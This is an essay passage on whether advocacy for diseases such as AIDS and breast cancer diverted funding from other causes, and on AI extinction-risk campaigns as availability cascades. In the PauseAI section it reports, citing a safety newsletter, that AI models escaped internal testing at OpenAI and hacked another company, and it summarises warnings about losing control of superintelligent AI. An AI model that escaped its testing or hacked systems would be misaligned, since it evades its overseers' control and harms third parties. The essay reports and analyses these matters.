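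Some of the causes that lost money may have been outside medicine. According to the same chapter, when medical research competed with other federal spending, the search for cures won out over programs that were more redistributive and more controversial. If a housing program lost money this way, comparing funding for breast cancer and hepatitis would not show it. This makes it harder to accept the book's broader claim that disease campaigns did not hurt other causes at all.

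In Healio's *Patient-led advocacy changed distribution of medical research funding* (2012), Best noted that the NIH budget had leveled off since her earlier study ended and wondered whether advocates would now compete harder. Hughes (2013), in *The disease olympics*, reported that advocacy becomes a zero-sum game when research budgets shrink. NIH funding for AIDS and breast cancer later fell while funding for lung cancer and Alzheimer's disease rose. This looks more like competition than anything in the 1990s, though changes in the science could also explain the shift.

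Healio also reported that advocacy drew money away from diseases that affect disadvantaged groups, including women and Black Americans. This may be consistent with the later book, because the earlier study measured how NIH funding was distributed. Funding for those diseases could have grown more slowly than funding for others as the total increased, rather than fallen.

Even when one disease wins a grant at another's expense, research on the other may lose less than it appears to. *Cross-disease spillover from research funding* (2024) used data from the world's largest funders of biomedical research and found that money aimed at one disease often leads to publications about others.

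Breast cancer campaigns might also have crowded out other work on breast cancer. Mainstream groups promoted mammograms and research, and a company that makes breast cancer drugs created Breast Cancer Awareness Month, so activists worried about carcinogens in the environment had reason to feel ignored. But Oxford University Press' *The trouble with disease awareness campaigns* describes how one such group, Breast Cancer Action, used the month to launch its own campaign against carcinogenic chemicals. The pink ribbon campaigns had drawn a larger audience than a small organization could have reached alone. One example can't show that such groups gained on balance, but it shows how crowding in can work between groups that disagree.

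### Aid for everything else grew more slowly

Displacement is easier to look for in foreign aid, because HIV/AIDS went from a minor item to the largest one within about a decade and researchers can compare many recipient countries. Jeremy Shiffman, who studies how donors choose their health priorities, examined aid commitments from 1992 to 2005. The Center for Global Development's *Is Donor Spending on AIDS a "Gross Misallocation of Resources"?* (2008) summarizes his figures, in which HIV/AIDS rose from about 5 to about 30 percent of health aid while total health aid roughly quadrupled.

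Multiplying the shares by the totals gives a rough idea of what happened to the rest.

| In 2004 dollars | 1992–93 | 2003–05 |
|---|---|---|
| Total health aid | $2.7 billion | $11.1 billion |
| HIV/AIDS | about $0.1 billion | about $3.3 billion |
| All other health aid | about $2.6 billion | about $7.8 billion |

The share of the total going to other health causes fell from 95 to 70 percent, but their funding tripled. Aid for other infectious diseases and for general health systems grew. Of Shiffman's four categories, only population aid, mostly for family planning, shrank in real terms. He concluded that displacement was probably occurring, but that growth in the total may have reduced it.

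As the Center for Global Development pointed out, nobody knows whether the other categories would have received the AIDS money or would have grown less without the attention that AIDS brought to health in poor countries. The Rwandan government had called the share going to AIDS a "gross misallocation of resources" in a country where 3 percent of people were infected. That complaint is valid only if Rwanda could have received the same money for something else.

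The pattern is more extreme in American aid. *'Show me the money'* (Carroll, Ruzgar and colleagues, 2024) tracked US health aid from 1995 to 2019. The share for sexually transmitted diseases, presumably nearly all for HIV/AIDS, rose from 10 percent in 1995 to 65 percent in 2007. Over the same years, the share for strengthening health systems, such as training staff and building clinics, fell from 42 percent to 4 percent.

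In dollars, however, health-system aid showed no significant trend over the 24 years. The median was $615 million a year, while total US health aid rose from $1.5 billion to $6.1 billion. Carroll and colleagues write that focusing on particular diseases often diverts funding from the rest of the health system. Their own figures support this less clearly, because health systems missed out on a boom in aid but had no lasting cut. Aid for specific diseases also rose sharply when they excluded HIV/AIDS, so American donors' preference for funding specific diseases extended well beyond AIDS.

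The evidence of an actual loss of money is stronger for reproductive health. It received 48 percent of US health aid in 1995, or about $720 million. In 2004 it received only 2 percent, which would have been less than $170 million even if total aid had already reached its 2007 level. Its share later recovered in part, but never rose above 20 percent. The timing suggests that AIDS may have drawn money away, but family planning also had political opponents in Washington who might have cut it anyway.

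### A regression that found displacement

Lordan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of HIV aid from everything else that was changing. They used aid payments to 44 countries between 1991 and 2007. For each country, they asked whether an increase in HIV aid went along with a decrease in the dollars it received for malaria, tuberculosis, the general health sector or other health concerns. Their equation, slightly simplified, is:

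log W(j,t) = b1 log H(j,t) + b2 log H(rest,t) + b3 log H(j,t−1) + b4 log H(rest,t−1) + b5 log W(j,t−1) + c X(j,t) + u(j) + v(t) + error

For malaria, W(j,t) is the malaria aid that country j receives in year t. H(j,t) is its HIV aid that year, and H(rest,t) is the HIV aid to all other countries. The terms with t−1 are the previous year's amounts, which matter because donors often commit money in advance. X(j,t) is the country's income. The term u(j) covers lasting features of the country, such as its geography, and v(t) covers anything that affects every country in a given year.

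If b1 or b3 is negative, HIV aid displaces malaria aid within the same country. If b2 or b4 is negative, HIV aid to one country, such as Zambia, displaces malaria aid to another, such as Benin. The coefficient b5 measures the tendency of this year's malaria aid to resemble last year's. Because the amounts are in logarithms, each coefficient is roughly the percentage change in malaria aid associated with a 1 percent increase in the corresponding amount.

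The main estimates for HIV aid to the same country were:

| Aid for | HIV aid this year (b1) | HIV aid last year (b3) |
|---|---|---|
| Health sector | −0.088 (significant) | −3.64 |
| Malaria | 0.030 | −10.64 (significant) |
| Tuberculosis | −0.013 | −1.08 |
| Other health concerns | 0.008 | −1.69 |

The result for the health sector is modest and believable. A 1 percent increase in HIV aid went with a 0.09 percent decrease in health-sector aid, so doubling a country's HIV aid would reduce its health-sector aid by about 6 percent. Lordan and colleagues detected no displacement of tuberculosis aid. They thought this unsurprising, because people with HIV are much more likely to develop active tuberculosis, which gives donors a reason to fund the two together.

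The malaria result is much stranger. According to the discussion paper, a 1 percent increase in HIV aid one year led to an 11 percent decrease in malaria aid the next, which matches the coefficient in its table. Taken literally, that coefficient means a 10 percent increase in HIV aid would eliminate nearly two-thirds of a country's malaria aid, and doubling HIV aid would leave about one dollar in 1,600. HIV aid grew many times over in this period, so malaria programs would have nearly disappeared wherever that happened.

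Stürenburg, Forster and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning*, used a language model to sort 3.7 million aid projects by disease. Between 2000 and 2022, worldwide aid for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections grew about 40-fold, from $174 million to $6.9 billion, while aid for malaria and neglected tropical diseases grew about 47-fold, from $77 million to $3.6 billion. Malaria aid might still have suffered in countries where HIV aid grew unusually fast, but hardly on the scale the coefficient implies.

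A scaling error in the variable for last year's HIV aid seems a likelier explanation than a misprint, though this is a guess. All four of the table's estimates for last year's HIV aid, including those that are not statistically significant, are far larger than those for this year's, and the malaria figure stays near −10 in the paper's alternative versions of the regression. Dividing last year's estimates by 100 would bring them into line with the others, and doubling HIV aid would then reduce malaria aid by about 7 percent. This correction would not change the result's direction or statistical significance. In the abstract of the published article (*Social Science & Medicine*, 2011), Lordan and colleagues still call the displacement of malaria aid "large and worrying" but give no figure.

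The finding of no displacement between countries is also weaker than it sounds. In any one year, HIV aid to "all other countries" is almost the same for Benin as for Peru, and v(t) already absorbs whatever is the same for every country that year. This leaves very little variation for estimating b2 and b4. The regression also can't show whether AIDS campaigns raised or lowered malaria aid everywhere at once, because v(t) would absorb that effect. If the campaigns made donors more generous toward global health in general, which would be the equivalent of Best's argument about NIH, the regression would not detect it.

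Lordan and colleagues no longer detected displacement when they looked only at countries where at most 1 percent of adults had HIV. They suggest that donors face less media pressure to fund HIV programs there. But that sample was smaller, and one of its estimates for the health sector, for last year's HIV aid, was larger than before (−5.6 instead of −3.6), though neither was statistically significant. The effect may have been absent in those countries, or there may have been too little data to detect it.

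Aid is also only part of what a country spends on health, so a regression on aid alone would miss changes in the government's own spending. If donors pay for a country's HIV drugs, its government might move its own money to malaria, or to roads. Haakenstad, Moses and colleagues, in *How does domestic HIV/AIDS financing respond to declines in development assistance*, note that government health spending generally grows less when aid increases than it would have without the aid. But governments may instead spend more of their own money on HIV when donors do. *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* cites research suggesting that this happened in Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand, which could have left less for other diseases.

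### Nurses, vaccines and empty shelves

HIV programs could have taken staff as well as money from other health services, for example when a well-funded HIV charity hired a nurse from a small clinic. Medical Xpress' *Study finds HIV/AIDS funding does not undermine health care* (2012) describes research from Ethiopia, where AIDS money may have encouraged health workers to leave the public sector for nongovernmental organizations. Death rates still fell nationwide, immunization rates rose, and prenatal care improved.

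National averages can hide what happens in a particular clinic. Brugha, Simbaya and colleagues (2010), in *How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non- HIV priority services in Zambia*, therefore went through the records of 39 health facilities in three districts for 2004 to 2007. In the 16 facilities with complete records, the number of patients on antiretroviral drugs rose from about 5,000 to nearly 23,000.

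Family planning tended to grow most at the facilities where HIV treatment grew most, the opposite of what we would expect if HIV work had been taking staff time from other services. Across nine facilities, the rank correlation between the two growth rates was 0.83, where 1 would mean that the facilities came in exactly the same order on both. Programs to prevent mothers from passing on HIV also grew together with prenatal care, with a correlation of 0.50, but that is less surprising because women usually enter those programs through prenatal clinics.

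Vaccination did not follow the same pattern. The proportion of infants who received all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from 73 to 91 percent overall, but the increase at each facility was not correlated with its growth in HIV treatment. Leaving out two facilities changed the correlation from zero to 0.75, so none of these correlations is strong evidence. A well-run clinic may also improve all its services whether or not it receives HIV money.

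The difference was clearer in drug supplies. Only 7 percent of facilities that stocked antiretroviral drugs had run out of them in the previous year, while half had run out of Coartem, the main malaria drug. HIV programs had evidently solved a supply problem that malaria programs had not. A patient with malaria might reasonably resent this unequal treatment, but it is harder to say whether Coartem would have been in stock without the HIV programs, because Brugha and colleagues had no comparable districts where HIV services had stayed small.

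### The dispute over AIDS exceptionalism

By 2007 these worries had become a public argument over "AIDS exceptionalism." *The history of AIDS exceptionalism* (Smith and Whiteside, 2010) traces the idea to the 1980s, when activists and health officials in rich countries argued that AIDS needed a special response that protected patients' rights. The term later came to mean the separate organizations and very large sums that donors devoted to AIDS in poor countries.

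The most prominent critic, Roger England, pointed out in a series of opinion pieces in the *British Medical Journal* that HIV caused 3.7 percent of deaths but received 25 percent of international health aid. He thought bed nets, immunization and care for childhood diseases would have been better value. He also accused UNAIDS, the United Nations' joint program on AIDS, of creating "the biggest vertical programme in history," meaning one organized around a single disease. In his view, the programme drew health workers out of the public sector, burdened governments with extra reporting and took away their control over spending.

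UNAIDS and the World Health Organization replied that critics overestimated their power. Other defenders argued that HIV money had improved access to other health services in neglected areas. As evidence of value for money, they could cite a panel of eight economists, convened in Copenhagen in 2004, that ranked control of HIV/AIDS first among investments in health and nutrition. The price of treatment also fell from about $10,000 per patient per year in 2000 to less than $100 by 2010, after activists fought drug companies over patents, so England's comparison with bed nets would have looked quite different in 2010 than in 2000.

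MacDevette (2011), in *Disease burden, proportionality and the AIDS funding debate*, notes that England did not explain how he arrived at his earlier figures, which put HIV at 5 percent of the disease burden in poorer countries and 21 percent of health aid. MacDevette also objects to judging donors' spending without considering government spending, because it makes sense for donors to concentrate on something else if a government already pays to deal with most childhood illnesses.

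He therefore compared AIDS's share of all health spending in each country, including the government's own, with its share of the disease burden in 2008. In most countries, AIDS's share of spending was larger than its share of the burden. But the combined excess in those countries was far smaller than the combined shortfall in the rest, and South Africa had the largest shortfall. The same data could therefore be used to argue that most countries overspent on AIDS or that the world as a whole underspent on it.

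The imbalance in aid has lasted. Stürenburg and colleagues found that HIV and other sexually transmitted infections made up 6 percent of the disease burden but received 34 percent of disease-specific health aid over roughly two decades. Noncommunicable diseases, such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes, made up 59.5 percent of the burden and received 2.5 percent of the aid. Within HIV, though, aid mostly matched need, since countries with a heavier burden tended to receive more per person.

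Stürenburg and colleagues warn against treating these gaps as proof of misallocation, partly because donors may have good reasons not to fund diseases in proportion to their burden, such as stopping contagion. The gaps are even weaker evidence that one cause took money from another. England did not show that donors would have bought more bed nets if AIDS had received less. People who were angry or frightened about AIDS had pressed for AIDS money, while no comparable movement was asking for money to treat high blood pressure in poor countries.

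### What happened when HIV money fell

In 2025 donors cut HIV funding more sharply than ever before, which offers a rough test of whether HIV programs had been taking money from other diseases. If they had, a large cut should have left more money for those diseases. *Donor Government Funding for HIV in Low- and Middle-Income Countries in 2025*, a report by the American health research organization KFF and UNAIDS, found that this funding fell 25 percent, from $8.3 billion to $6.2 billion. The United States, which had frozen and then canceled many HIV projects and closed its main aid agency, accounted for the whole decrease. Funding from all other donors stayed flat at $1.6 billion.

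There is little sign that the money went to other diseases. Development aid of all kinds fell by 23 percent in the same year, and American HIV funding fell less steeply than American aid as a whole. KFF tracks only HIV, so some other disease may have gained, but its figures for the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria suggest that funding for the other two diseases also fell. KFF counts 52 percent of each government's contribution to the fund as HIV money, and that portion fell by $470 million. The rest, which mostly pays for tuberculosis and malaria programs, would then have fallen by about $430 million. Part of that drop reflects the timing of American payments, so the real loss may be smaller.

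No one else filled the gap for HIV either. The total HIV funding available from all sources, including the affected countries' own budgets, fell by 18 percent. Congress kept approving HIV money at the usual level, so the administration could still spend some of what it held back.

All this is consistent with the idea that cutting money for AIDS can reduce total funding without giving other causes more. But the American government was cutting foreign aid in general, and had not decided that malaria deserved the money more. The cuts are therefore weak evidence of what donors would have done in 2003 if nobody had campaigned about AIDS.

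The other donors' budgets might be more informative. Their HIV funding halved between 2011 and 2025, from $3.2 billion to $1.6 billion, before the American cuts began. If governments such as France's and Germany's put the savings into other health programs, HIV had probably been competing with those programs for money. If the savings left the health budget, Best's argument would look stronger abroad as well as at home.

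## Are campaigners on catastrophic AI risk availability entrepreneurs?

The organizers of the main campaigns about catastrophic AI risk are availability entrepreneurs by Kuran and Sunstein's definition. They aim to focus public attention on one danger, and some have said so. But they have relied more on famous supporters than on vivid cases, because human extinction has no past cases. Advocates who work on present harms and some people who think the alarm is overblown use many of the same methods.

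### Open letters and a bestseller

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. It collected 31,810 signatures.

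The letter's most vivid passage consists of four questions. Two are about losing control, including whether to develop "nonhuman minds" that might one day outnumber and replace us. The other two are about propaganda and the loss of jobs, which are much closer to present harms. Its signatories also asked for watermarks to help people recognize synthetic content and for legal liability when AI causes harm. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) recounts that researchers who worked on present harms still objected that the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks.

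Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a much shorter statement, a single 22-word sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no specific demands and describes no scenario. Most of its influence came from its signers, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

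The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added vivid historical examples that the statement lacked. It quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer on the atomic bomb, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, pointed out that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19. Such comparisons give people easily remembered examples to associate with a danger that has none of its own. The press release also said it was crucial to address the harms AI was already causing.

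The organizers were fairly open about wanting to make the most severe risks easier to discuss. The statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about these risks and that the statement aimed to overcome this difficulty. In *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, a post announcing the statement, they said they hoped to move the subject "further into the overton window," the range of opinions that people can express in public without seeming extreme. This problem fits Kuran and Sunstein's account, since a researcher who fears looking foolish is more likely to speak up after Hinton has.

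In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that if anyone uses anything like current techniques to build an AI far smarter than people, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." They added that they were not exaggerating for effect, and that they hoped to rally decision-makers and ordinary people. The book describes one way the extinction might happen. Its British publisher called such an AI "a global suicide bomb."

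Yudkowsky and Soares's book became an immediate New York Times bestseller, according to its American publisher's listing. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's AI center, endorsed the book because he thought its proposals deserved serious consideration, though he doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction. The actor Stephen Fry, another endorser, said he wanted to stand over every political and corporate leader until they had read it.

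Fry also signed the next big statement, which the Future of Life Institute launched on October 22, 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms all humans at most mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the signers. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a later posting of the institute's press release, lists five Nobel laureates, several evangelical leaders and President Obama's national security adviser. The introduction to the *Statement on Superintelligence* says that it aims to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to build such systems,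 that is, to let people who oppose it know that others do too.

The institute released a poll at the same time, in which only 5 percent of Americans supported the current state of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." He overstated the result, because the other 95 percent includes people with no opinion, and those who reject the status quo may want any of several things. In the poll, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

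The Future of Life Institute reported coverage by outlets including the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC and the Guardian, and more than 15,000 signatures on the first day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon reported more than 50,000, and the total later passed 134,000.

### From two protesters to tens of thousands

PauseAI, a protest group, wants governments to stop companies from developing more powerful AI. Two people attended its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). The group grew steadily for three years, and then tens of thousands of people signed up within days in September 2026.

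The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported that in July AI models escaped from internal testing at OpenAI and hacked another company. This gave campaigners a real incident to point to. Then on September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ..." One of his posts had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it two days later. By then researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had issued their own warnings, and cable news was covering the story heavily.

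The following week PauseAI took the warnings to Downing Street. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) attributed the figure in its headline to an Anthropic researcher, who put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told Foot, "Suddenly the message clicks." But Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon had not explained what people should do about the risk.

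The September 2026 episode looks the most like an availability cascade. It had a memorable event, people who spoke up one after another, and heavy news coverage. But Coxon wrote that senior researchers already had these fears and toned them down in the press to sound sensible. If he was right, his posts made it easier for his colleagues to say in public what many already thought, rather than persuading them of anything.

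For the public, however, nine researchers' warnings were better evidence than one but weaker than nine independent assessments, because people who work at three rival companies in one small field read the same papers and talk to one another.

Signing up online is also easier than marching. In *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, Mills (2026) counted around 1,000 protesters at PauseAI's London rally on November 21, while Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reported hundreds.

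### The statement on Anthropic

The most recent campaign targets Anthropic. On November 18, 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and activists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that the company is "not a safe AI company." The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) said the center had "joined" this coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86* that the center had led it and that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement.

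The organizers timed the statement well, because reporters were already writing about Anthropic's share sale, which raised more than $81 billion, the largest ever. The statement contains no scenario and does not mention extinction, but the mix of signers was new. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, noted that they included "accelerationists," who want AI built as fast as possible, alongside AI safety researchers and AI ethicists. The leaders of PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute signed, as did the head of the Authors Guild and Émile Torres, a philosopher who has attacked the ideas behind much of the work on existential risk.

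Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in 2023. Three years later, the center accused his company of using "safety branding" to appeal to investors, employees and the public. That is close to calling Anthropic itself a selfish availability entrepreneur.

### Famous names more than vivid images

The campaigns had different ingredients, as a comparison shows.

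| Campaign | Trigger | Most vivid image | Prominent supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Release of GPT-4 | Nonhuman minds that replace us | More than 30,000 signers |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | No single event | Nuclear war | Hinton, Bengio, heads of three AI companies |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | No single event | Everyone on Earth dies | Stephen Fry, a retired general |
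| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | No single event | None in the text | Prince Harry, Steve Bannon, Hinton |
| Protests, September 2026 | Coxon's resignation, hacking by AI | A 10 percent chance of extinction | Researchers at AI companies |
| Statement on Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic's share sale | None in the text | Nobel, Turing and Fields medal winners |

Every campaign had many or prominent supporters, but only half had an obvious trigger, and two had no striking image. This is a little surprising because, under the theory, we would expect the campaigners to rely on vivid cases. They mostly had lists of supporters' names, whereas Gibbs and her neighbors at Love Canal had sick children and chemicals in their basements.

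A famous name can make a claim easier to remember, but it persuades people mainly because they trust the person. That trust belongs to the informational part of a cascade and has little to do with the availability heuristic.

Some of the same people also took part in several of these campaigns. Hinton and Bengio signed both the 2023 extinction statement and the 2025 one on superintelligence. Soares signed the extinction statement, co-wrote the book and signed the statement on Anthropic. Tegmark praised the book on its website, signed the statement on Anthropic and runs the institute behind two of the other campaigns. Someone who has come across all of these may have heard from fewer people than it seems. Lists of signers also leave out everyone who declined, although the Center for AI Safety noted in 2023 that no leaders from Meta had signed.

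Still, it makes more sense to listen to Hinton about neural networks than to a worried neighbor about toxicology. But outsiders can't easily tell how many of the experts have examined the question themselves rather than trusted a colleague.

Legislative hearings helped turn the alarm over Love Canal into law. None of the four statements included a demand for hearings, but in July 2023 three signers of the extinction statement, Amodei, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, testified before a US Senate subcommittee about how to regulate AI.

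### Does the label insult sincere experts?

Bengio might fairly object to being called an entrepreneur, because the word suggests he has something to sell, when he may simply have looked at the evidence and become frightened. According to Bristow and colleagues, people who worry about losing control of AI already complain that their critics call them alarmist or pseudo-religious instead of answering their arguments. The term "availability entrepreneur" could easily be used in the same way.

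The definition, however, does not depend on whether someone is sincere or right. Hendrycks told reporters in 2023 that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are," according to ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. He can believe that completely and, like Gibbs, still be an availability entrepreneur. Even Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who criticizes AI regulation and whose firm invests in AI companies, writes in *Availability Cascades* that you can't judge whether a topic matters by the existence or size of a cascade. He has called Kuran and Sunstein's paper the most important he has come across in 20 years.

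The definition requires that someone understands how public beliefs spread and tries to use that understanding, which excludes many of the people on the lists. A physicist who signs a statement because a friend asked her to, or a computer scientist who answers a reporter's question honestly, is not trying to start a cascade. The organizers are trying to start one. They have written about common knowledge, the Overton window and rallying the public, and they time their statements and recruit actors and princes to sign them.

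Coxon is harder to classify. He insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt," and a resignation post can spread much further than its writer expected. But he addressed the warning to the whole world and evidently wanted people to worry more. Whether he counts as an availability entrepreneur depends on his intent, which we can't infer from the number of views.

The label becomes unfair mainly when people apply it to one side only.

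### Campaigns about present harms

Unlike PauseAI, advocates who work on present harms can present a victim. A retired woman who sent her savings to a scammer using a clone of her grandson's voice could describe the phone call to a committee, and most people listening would think of their own grandmother.

Their campaigns don't always take advantage of this. On December 5, 2026, Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, and a smaller British group called Pull The Plug held a "March Against The Machines" in London. Hundreds of people marched through the city behind giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Mills reported. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and environmental damage, and says that women, racialized people and trans people are among those hurt most. But it names no one whom AI has harmed,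 so the victims were harder to picture than Musk and Zuckerberg.

Campaigners against "AI slop" have examples that almost anyone can find on a phone. The term is a rude name for the cheap machine-made pictures, videos and text that fill social media. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (June 2026) described how mockery of slop had grown into organized campaigns by artists and activists over copyright, jobs and creative control. Slop may be the most available AI harm in the psychologists' sense, meaning the easiest to bring to mind, though it is hardly the worst. An illustrator who wants people to care about lost commissions can start with an ugly AI picture those people saw that morning.

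Some campaigns draw on both kinds of danger. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* advertised a protest across the United States on October 20, 2026. Its partners included a nurses' union, the Women's March, several climate groups and Stop the AI Race. To recruit people, it quoted a researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent.

Campaigners on catastrophic risk also borrow from campaigns about present harms. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute wrote a joint letter on present and future harms with Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns about AI. In 2026 it began working with the state of Florida on harm from AI companion apps, programs that act as a friend or romantic partner. When the institute launched its statement on superintelligence, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that AI companies would "groom our kids" and turn everyone into "slop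 junkies." These examples would also have suited a campaign about present harms. The institute's campaigns support Bristow and colleagues' argument that the picture of two opposing camps is too simple.

### Campaigns against the alarm

Kuran and Sunstein expected availability entrepreneurs to have rivals, and these campaigners have several kinds. Some attack the alarm itself. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, Eastman (2026) mocked protests in San Francisco, at an OpenAI office near Seattle and in Poland. The headline is itself an effective example of availability entrepreneurship, because a marching robot is easier to remember than an argument about whether the protesters are wrong.

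Others question the campaigners themselves. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) described a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic" and noted that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. Coxon had said he spent three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so both accounts may be true. The length of his time at Anthropic is relevant to judging what he saw there, but it has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

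A company can also respond to a warning by pointing to a different danger. In July 2026 Tegmark described the state of AI safety as "big, flashing red warning lights and fire alarms," in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The French company Mistral, which lets customers download and adapt its models, objected that the report under discussion penalized this approach. It warned instead about a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone else. This concern is reasonable, and it also favors Mistral's products.

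Companies promote hopes as well as fears. Pull The Plug complains that the government and large technology companies keep promising new jobs and economic growth. Andreessen says every startup founder is an availability entrepreneur, whose job is to put a product at the front of people's minds. He admits that his own essay is an attempt to start an availability cascade about availability cascades.

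### Which danger is easier to picture?

Extinction is more dramatic than present harms, but present harms are easier to recall, and the availability heuristic depends on recall. Decades of films have helped people imagine the end of the world, but may also lead them to treat it as fiction. One marcher at PauseAI's November rally told Anadolu Agency that he knew his fears sounded crazy and like science fiction. According to Bristow and colleagues, critics say that campaigners often fail to explain at all how AI would kill everyone. That complaint suggests the danger is not already vivid.

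PauseAI's history also suggests that events attract more support than warnings do. Three years of warnings about the future brought the group steady growth from a very small start. Its growth surged after AI hacked a company and an insider resigned, which gave it real events to talk about. More incidents of this kind would make catastrophe easier to picture, even if none of them came close to killing anyone.

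Some present harms are easier to picture than others. Slop and voice-cloning fraud are easy to picture, but bias in hiring software is harder because a rejected applicant usually never learns the reason. It may take a statistical comparison of thousands of applications to show that the software treated anyone unfairly. Campaigners against biased software may therefore have more trouble winning attention than those who warn about extinction, while campaigners against fraud may have less.

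## Why do critics say that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics say that warnings of catastrophe take attention and money away from harms AI is already causing, often to the benefit of the companies responsible for them. This is the distraction argument. Put as strongly as possible, it has four premises:

1. Money and attention for the dangers of AI are limited.
2. Catastrophic risk attracts more of both than it deserves.
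3. Work on present harms loses what catastrophic risk gains.
4. People suffer because of that loss.

If all four premises are true, the warnings do harm even when they are sincere. But someone who thinks AI has a good chance of killing everyone might accept every premise except the second and want even more money moved from present harms to preventing catastrophe, much as a hospital takes nurses off routine wards during an epidemic. Critics seldom state all four premises, and they disagree about what the warnings divert.

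### Competition for public attention

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a response to the 2023 extinction statement, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues pointed out that governments pass only so many laws a year and academics can study only so many risks. They added that people take cues from one another about what to attend to, so public attention gathers on a few subjects, which is close to Kuran and Sunstein's account of a cascade. The statement had called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. Richards and colleagues took the word "priority" literally and wrote that it "necessarily implies that we will divert attention and resources" from problems such as biased decisions, lost privacy and the effects of AI on workers.

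Richards and colleagues expected climate change, pandemics and migration crises to lose attention too, so only part of the diverted attention would come from present AI harms. Total attention to AI also grew enormously after ChatGPT's release in 2022, and warnings of extinction may have increased it further. Richards and colleagues accepted that talk of rogue AI could interest policymakers and the public in AI safety, but they worried that such an emotive subject might backfire. They also thought some research on extinction was worthwhile, so they objected mainly to the priority it was given.

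In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (AI Snake Oil), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar complaint about the pause letter. Narayanan has since said publicly that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks the warnings did not distract individuals or the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, groups working on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts, despite their reluctance to work together.

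### Who benefits from the warnings?

The pause letter cited a well-known paper on language models, "Stochastic Parrots," and four of that paper's authors promptly objected, including Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR. They wrote in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems." They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. They liked some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Part of their concern was that people who blame a powerful digital mind may overlook the company that chose to use faulty hiring software.

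Another of the four, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that the letter promoted a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI," the Future of Life Institute. Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

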